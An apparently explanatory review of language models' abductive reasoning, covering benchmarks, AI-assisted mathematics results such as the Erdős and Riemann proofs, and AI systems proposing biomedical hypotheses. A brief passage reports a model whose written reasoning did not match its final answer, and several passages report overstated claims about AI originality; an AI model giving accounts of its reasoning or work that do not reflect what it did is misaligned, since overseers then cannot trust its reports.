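In AbductionBench, letting a model write out its reasoning before answering helped most when the explanation had to come from a chain of premises or findings. On a set of clinical cases, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B's score rose from 23.3 to 42.7 per cent. But GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent on a dataset where the answers are mechanisms in battery and materials research. This may be because the model settles on one idea early in its reasoning, but the study did not test this.

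Longer reasoning was associated with worse results. On short problems, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned in two steps and 53.1 per cent when it took eight. Harder problems tend to produce longer reasoning, so the extra steps may not have caused the lower accuracy.

In one True Detective puzzle, a salesman finds a customer, Louis, stabbed in a dressing room at 11:10. The salesman had last seen Louis walking about at 10:36. Another customer, Justin, went into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying anything. GPT-5.6-Luna worked out these times, called Justin "a likely suspect" and wrote that it needed to check the security footage, which it did not have. It then answered that the murderer was Ed, who had left the dressing rooms before Louis was last seen alive. The model had generated the right hypothesis and found the evidence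 for it, but selected the wrong one.

On a MuSR story with two suspects, Gemini-3.8-Flash ended its written reasoning with doubts about the janitor, Homer, but then gave the correct answer, Clara. AbductionBench therefore treats written reasoning as something the model produces, not as a record of how it reached its answer.

### Evidence that arrives in pieces

AbductionBench has one dataset where the evidence arrives in a fixed order and five where the model must ask for it.

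The fixed-order dataset, AthenaBench, is about identifying hacking groups. In each episode, the model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as a group's motives, its techniques and past incidents, over four to six turns. After each turn, it names a suspect. In 78.5 per cent of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. These repeated answers were usually wrong. The reported scores imply that 326 episodes began with a wrong answer, and only 7 of those ended with the right one.

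Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence, but a lack of knowledge could produce the same result. A model that has never learned how a particular group operates will not recognise it from more evidence. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48 per cent of episodes but was never right. Giving the models all the evidence at once would help separate the two causes, but AbductionBench does not include that comparison for AthenaBench. The models could also see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves.

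The word game Concept provides similar evidence. One player gives clues by marking pictures on a board, and the others guess the word. Gevers and Daelemans, in *Do You Get the Hint?*, found that people succeed over 90 per cent of the time, while no model they tested exceeded 40 per cent. Models had trouble correcting their first guesses as new clues came in. Ignorance of obscure hacking groups can't explain this result. Failure to revise explains only part of it, because the models also misread what the other players intended by their clues.

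The hardest AbductionBench task in which models have to ask for evidence was diagnosing faults in a cloud computing system by running diagnostic tools. An answer counted only if it named both the type of fault and the faulty component. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, solved 5 of 50 cases (10 per cent), and four of the eight models solved none.

On the medical and cloud tasks together, only 35 per cent of episodes opened with a relevant question or action. Those episodes ended in a correct answer 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for the others. The good opening may not have caused the success, because a model that understands a case will both ask better questions and diagnose it better. The share of questions and actions that were relevant also fell as episodes went on, from 52 to 25 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash, partly because the easy cases ended sooner.

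There are several reasons not to treat these scores as the limit of what AI can do:

- The eight models are small or mid-tier. None comes from Anthropic, and OpenAI's most capable models are absent.
- In the tasks with several turns, the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they could not switch it off.
- Each of these episodes ran only once.
- The researchers read samples of the automated judge's decisions and revised its instructions, but did not systematically measure how often it was right.

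The set-up may also have affected the medical results. On the interactive version of DDXPlus, the tiny Gemma-4-E2B chose the right disease in 44.0 per cent of cases and the much stronger Gemini-3.8-Flash in 22.0 per cent. The patient's replies came from a keyword search of a recorded questionnaire, so a well-phrased question may sometimes have retrieved the wrong reply. Graph of States did much better on computer faults at Lenovo. The two sets of faults differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 10.0 per cent probably depends on both the model and the system around it.

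### Finding out which rule has changed

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tests both frontier and mid-tier language models on a benchmark called Elenchos. The model gets a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing computation), and a second version whose rules may differ from the original's. It has to probe how the second version behaves and decide whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones. The task is like playing against a chess program that may have one illegal move built into it.

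Models often recognised that a system had been altered but struggled to identify the alteration. When several alterations interacted, the models often found only some of them. Letting the models reason more helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary.

Elenchos avoids two weaknesses of the other benchmarks. A program made the change, so the true explanation is known exactly, and the cases are newly generated, so a model is less likely to have memorised them. Elenchos also complicates the idea that selecting an explanation is easy and generating one is hard. According to Salimi and colleagues, the possible alterations come from a fixed catalogue, so the task is a form of selection. The models' difficulty therefore cannot come from a missing concept. Interactions between hypotheses were also a main source of difficulty in Bylander and colleagues' analysis.

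### Abduction compared with deduction and induction

Language models should do worse at abduction than at other kinds of reasoning if it needs some ability they lack. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three earlier studies and found a median accuracy of 79.96 per cent for deduction, 42.50 per cent for abduction and 28.8 per cent for induction. Models that did well at deduction often did badly at abduction. But the two kinds of reasoning were tested on different problems, and the deductive ones may have been easier. Salimi and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found abduction the easiest of the three.

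Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, compared abduction and deduction on problems that differed only in the direction of inference. They wrote 216 problems of each kind from the same sentences, swapping a premise with the conclusion as Peirce had in his bean example. Given no worked examples, GPT-4 got 72 per cent of the deductive problems right and 42 per cent of the abductive ones.

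Most of GPT-4's abductive errors came on problems where neither option was a good explanation. Half of the problems had a good explanation among the options, and GPT-4 chose it in 90 of 108 cases. In the other half, it never gave the correct response, which was that neither option was good. For example, one problem has the rule that everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy and the observation that some cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but their being spicy does not explain where they were made. Answering "the cakes are spicy" mistakes a consequence for an explanation and breaks Lipton's rule that even the best candidate must be good enough.

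This study tested old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3), at least one of which could learn the task. After eight worked examples, the larger Llama 3 correctly rejected both options 63 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent, and its overall score on abduction rose to 75 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for deduction. The same examples lowered GPT-4's abduction score to 29 per cent but greatly improved its deduction score, to 96 per cent.

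## New results in mathematics and algorithms since 2023

Benchmarks for abduction depend on answer keys, which may exclude a good explanation or leak into a model's training data. Open problems in mathematics largely avoid both difficulties, because they have no known solution for a model to memorise and a computer can often check a proposed solution without an answer key. Since 2023, language models have used such checks to go from breaking a few numerical records to proving conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

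### Editing programs and keeping the best

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and a computer scores them. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three on a line (including lines that wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, the largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote a function that ranked the points, and a fixed program went down the ranking, adding each point that did not complete a line. Any large set that a short function produces has some regularity, so FunSearch had much less to search than if it had tried sets of points directly.

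AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends the method to longer programs. It works in a loop:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. A language model receives some of the better programs so far and proposes changes to them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best correct programs join the collection, and the system returns to step 2.

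*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. If AlphaEvolve kept only the top-scoring programs, its collection could fill with near-copies of one program, so it also preserves variety. One technique is to let several populations evolve separately, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. This is only 2 per cent fewer, but the reduction compounds when the method is applied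 to blocks within blocks. A matrix with 1,024 rows has five such levels, so the new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90.

AlphaEvolve reached this result indirectly, by editing a program that uses numerical optimisation to search for multiplication methods. The evaluator recorded the fewest multiplications needed by any method the program found. Anyone can check the answer by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they combine into the 16 correct entries.

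AlphaEvolve still depends on a good deal of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. BACON drew a similar criticism because its creators chose the columns of data. AlphaEvolve's method does not, however, require one company's proprietary model. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

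### What an exact check is worth

A verifier can make a very unreliable source of ideas useful. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is right and that the proposals are independent. The chance that 30,000 proposals include at least one right one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.95

An exact verifier will find it, however bad the other proposals are. If the verifier sometimes passes a wrong proposal, the result changes quickly:

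| Wrong proposals that pass | Right survivors | Wrong survivors | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 300 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

On average, a check that stops 99 per cent of mistakes still leaves about 300 wrong proposals beside three right ones in this case. A second check of the same quality would cut the 300 to three only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models.

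The method also needs a model that does not keep repeating itself and a check cheap enough to run many times, since few laboratories could afford 30,000 experiments.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A solution is easiest to check when it is a concrete object. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had discovered using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is roughly that if a map defined by polynomials stretches small volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. To check a counterexample, a computer only has to calculate the stretching factor and show that the map sends two different points to the same place.

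Solving most open problems requires proving a general statement, and mathematicians increasingly do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

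Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search. It had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

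A subtler dispute followed in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results by GPT-6 Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The theorems could still be original solutions, since a new theorem can build on known ideas, but the company had overstated how much of the thinking was new.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

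Such announcements also leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, requiring that a solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to write a Lean proof of each conjecture or its negation. It got one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours, with no internet access or human help.

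A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. At $300 an attempt, that is about $10,000 per solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers accidentally gave it almost twice the intended budget. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded a third solution that cost $405.

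Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the number of conjectures Astra had resolved to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. The researchers ran 172 attempts on 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and none succeeded. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

The $405 solution disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that if a set has *n* members, its largest number cannot fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16 in the first example and 7/16 in the second, and the best previous construction reached about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small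 as one likes. Its proof constructs a series of matrices and turns them into sets of numbers, but does not specify how large the sets must be. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrays of points, and found this more natural.

One of the two solutions within the budget also contradicted Erdős. It concerns infinite networks that come very close to splitting into two groups with no links inside either group. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that colouring such a network so that no two linked points share a colour could still take infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the network is close enough to splitting in this way. It solved the problem in all six attempts, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six solutions.

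By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a newer OpenAI model that was not limited to the benchmark's budget, so the rise from two to 17 does not measure progress under equal conditions.

Because the problems were open, no model could have copied a complete solution. But Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell such a change from an important new idea.

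### The Navier–Stokes problem

The newer model had already produced a more famous result. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

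∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure (divided by the density), *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The official wording allows a smooth outside force in a proof that the flow can break down.

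Almost any flow satisfies the equation for some force, because one can choose *u* and *p* and then calculate the *f* that makes the two sides equal. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. The other terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel to leave a smooth force.

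About 10,000 copies of the model, working together as agents, reached the result after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof. People steered the search. They told some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When a smaller group solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, people gave that solution to the agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem and moved more agents to it. They also used Codex, another OpenAI program, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

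Whether the solution counts as original is in dispute. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the two alleged OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this and notes that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, but concedes it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

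Mediafax reports in *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* that the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and wants further checks. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from the unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The prompt, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

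The 9 per cent obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000 is not a success rate, because some families contain only partial solutions and OpenAI chose what to publish. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks it should, and in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* he advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model.

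Some of the results have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with formal proofs at the time of release. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, a check that misses errors could let false results through. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. It revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and a citation. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

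Checking by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder and found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

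Experts have worked through at least one major result, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis. Proposed in 1859, the hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only on the line where the real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Proving it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI's model claimed a weaker result, that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrowed towards nothing higher up the plane. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get an "instant Fields Medal", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the proof.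 The result was one of the few that did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure, so it is weak evidence about what a single prompt can achieve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. It consists of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof and confirmed that it used Mathlib's standard statement of the hypothesis. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers to guard against a fault in any one of them. Sutherland checked separately and found that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

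This is about the strongest evidence a verifier can provide. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026), because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Whether finding a proof is abduction

A finished proof is deductive, but finding it may also take induction and abduction. For example, the sums 1, 1+3, 1+3+5 and 1+3+5+7 are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are all squares. Concluding that the pattern continues is induction. Someone may then suppose that each odd number is an L-shaped border that turns a square of dots into the next larger square. This step fits Peirce's schema for abduction, because if the supposition were true, the sums would be squares as a matter of course.

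Mathematicians sometimes work backwards from a theorem they hope to prove. If a certain lemma (an intermediate statement) were true, the theorem would follow, so the lemma is worth investigating. This reasoning has the form of abduction, except that the theorem is a goal, not an observation. Peirce, however, classed proofs that need an added idea or construction as a kind of deduction, which he called "theorematic". Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

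AlphaEvolve does not fit the definition of abduction well, because it searches for a high-scoring construction and has no observation to explain. It shows that a language model can generate candidates that nobody had thought of, but in Boden's terms this is exploration of a space that people defined. Astra's work on the Erdős problems comes closer to abduction. People supplied each conjecture, but Astra had to find the lemmas and constructions and determine whether the conjecture was true. In at least two cases, the answer differed from the one Erdős expected.

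Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them. The October release may contain some evidence about finding problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of its questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's query about this.

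Mathematicians disagree about how much the results are worth to their field. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, thinks AI systems rose during 2026 from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the October release the start of a new era. But 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter, since signed by more than 8,000 colleagues, that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Their complaint applies even if the proofs are correct. It resembles Lipton's distinction between likely and lovely explanations, since Lean can make a theorem certain without helping anyone see why it is true.

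The Riemann proof is the best place to look for creative abduction. In March 2026 Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other. But Alpöge says he published before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics, and that his work with AI ran to more than 250,000 pages. He also says Claude far outpaced him near the end, but it is unclear who had the decisive ideas earlier.

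Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who did not use AI. If his proof holds up, they may be able to compare the two proofs and see whether Claude and Alpöge needed the same new concepts as he did.

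## Hypotheses put to the test in science since 2025

A computer can check a mathematical proof quickly, but a biologist testing whether a drug works has to grow cells, treat them and wait. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Somebody therefore has to choose the few hypotheses worth testing and then interpret the results.

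Since 2025 several companies and institutes have announced AI systems that make discoveries in biology. These announcements often don't distinguish between proposing a hypothesis, testing it and interpreting the result. Adam and the Chalmers yeast system did much of their own testing with robots. In most of the newer projects, language models proposed the hypotheses and people did the laboratory work.

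### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist describes in ordinary language. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain, several agents then share the work, each of them the language model Gemini 2.0 with different instructions:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
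2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, as a journal's referee would.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs and a simulated debate decides the winner.
4. An evolution agent revises the leaders by combining them, simplifying them or drawing analogies.
5. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and passes them to the other agents, and the cycle repeats.

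The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank themselves. If two hypotheses have ratings *a* and *b*, the standard formula gives the first one's expected chance of winning as

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Co-Scientist rates hypotheses by pitting them against each other in matches. The winner takes points from the loser, and more points if the win was unexpected. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. The language model Gemini decides who wins, whereas a chess game is decided by the position on the board, so a high rating means only that Gemini has repeatedly chosen that hypothesis over others.

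Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose the longer the system ran and showed no sign of levelling off. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than the experts' best guesses. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on any independent measure of truth.

The experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 of these goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if the systems were ranked at random.

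### How genetic islands cross between species

Co-Scientist's best-known test concerned stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which are found in bacterial chromosomes and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They spread by using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head (or capsid), which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI makes its own head but no tail. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs turned up in quite different species.

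José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found by experiment how cf-PICIs spread across species, but had not published the result when they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs attach to the tails of many different phages, as the laboratory had found. The reasoning fits Peirce's schema well, because the spread across species is surprising but would be a matter of course if cf-PICIs could use many kinds of tail.

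New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) pointed out that most of the answer had already been published. The same laboratory had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take tails from phages, and the researchers had given it to Co-Scientist. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces that the system had put together.

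Both points seem right. In 2023 the researchers believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which lets it use tails from the phages of other species. Co-Scientist therefore added the step past that limit. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have overlooked the limit that had held the researchers back. That would still be useful, but it is a much smaller step than working out from nothing how the elements spread.

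The researchers also chose the question, ran the experiments and recognised the right answer. Penadés told the BBC, in *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* (2025), that the system had offered four other hypotheses that made sense, including one his laboratory had never thought of and was now working on. That hypothesis may be the better test of originality, since nobody knew the answer in advance. Penadés and Costa are not impartial judges, because they are also co-authors of Google's paper.

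### Drugs that work in a dish

Gottweis and colleagues also asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. For the first trial, oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked candidates to test in the laboratory. For the second, experts picked three drugs from a list that Co-Scientist had limited to drugs with no earlier evidence in this disease.

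| What Co-Scientist proposed | Number tested | Result in cultured cells |
|---|---|---|
| Single drugs, some with earlier evidence | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Single drugs without earlier evidence | 3 | 1 clearly inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Combinations of two or three drugs | 7 | 2 reinforced each other in both cell lines |

These rates describe the system and the experts together, because nobody tested a random sample of the system's proposals or of the experts' own.

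The results for KIRA6, the one success in the second trial, depended heavily on the choice of cells. KIRA6 reached half its maximum effect at only 10 nanomoles per litre in one line of leukaemia cells, compared with 180 in the non-cancerous control cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomoles per litre, so a dose high enough to affect them would harm the control cells first.

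Co-Scientist's interpretation was weaker still for binimetinib, one of the drugs from the first trial. An earlier clinical trial had found that binimetinib did little for leukaemia patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist sensibly suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. But in a later analysis it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, on the grounds that binimetinib does not interact badly with common antifungal medicines. The point about antifungals may be correct, but it does not address the clinical trial's finding.

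Co-Scientist's third project was to find drug targets for liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Experts chose three of the targets it proposed, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that these drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis and that there was nothing new in the result.

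### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, built Robin, a system that also analysed the results of its experiments (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers set it to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Its literature-search agents proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away the debris that light-sensing cells shed. Robin then listed drugs that might do this and planned the experiments. People carried them out, and another agent analysed the data.

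The best candidate was ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for glaucoma, another eye disease. It made cultured cells take up more debris. Robin proposed a further experiment to find out why, and its analysis showed increased activity in ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats. This change could be a side effect of the drug rather than the reason it works, and the evidence comes from cells, not patients. FutureHouse states that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease, but researchers had already studied related drugs in the other main form, so the novelty is fairly narrow.

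Kosmos, Robin's successor, works from a dataset and a broad objective and does no laboratory work. For up to 12 hours, it cycles through analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses. A shared record of findings keeps its agents working on the same problem. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues report in *Kosmos* (2025) that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run.

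Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4 per cent of them accurate. The figure varied with the kind of statement:

| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate (%) |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5 |
| Published literature | 82.1 |
| Synthesis of several findings | 57.9 |

Kosmos was thus least reliable at interpretation, where errors are also hardest to notice. At its overall accuracy of 79.4%, if a conclusion rests on three statements and errors are independent, all three are correct only about half the time (0.794³ ≈ 0.50).

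Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries by the AI system Kosmos. Three reproduced findings from unpublished or recently posted manuscripts that Kosmos had not consulted during the run, and the researchers regard the other four as new. Their collaborators estimated that one long run did about six months of their own work, but nobody measured this. People had collected every dataset, so they had already decided what was worth measuring.

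### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, announced the first result of its new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) stated that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Ordinary search programs sort genes by features specified in advance, so they miss other oddities. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wanted to know whether language models searching for reverse transcriptases would notice such oddities. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and biologists value them as laboratory tools.

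Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and asked them to find new systems. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, which they narrowed to some 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, one agent read the raw letters of a stretch of DNA next to an unusual group of the enzymes and noticed that a short sequence kept recurring. The instructions had not mentioned repeats. The agent counted them, measured the gaps between them and compared the pattern with known systems before writing a report for the scientists.

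The pattern of DNA repeats resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for gene editing. In CRISPR, short RNA molecules copied from the repetitive DNA guide an enzyme to its target. Anthropic suspects that the new system, which it calls ART, might work similarly. But the gaps between ART's repeats are several times longer, and it lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting enzymes.

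Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work. They put the repeats into *E. coli* and confirmed that the cells made small RNA molecules from them. Data from another group's 2022 experiment also showed large amounts of these RNAs when a phage infected bacteria. Claude had suggested an explanation for the pattern it found, but that explanation remains untested. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it copies these RNAs. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or explain what the system does.

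A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. By his account, reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026, first published by The New York Times), he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application that covers them. He said his group had noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same 2022 data. The group had not published any of this, but it had regularly used Claude for three years, and Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

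Mestre's claim to have been first looks strong. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that documented his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he and others had known about the systems for years. If Mestre was first, ART is not an original solution, even if Claude found it unaided.

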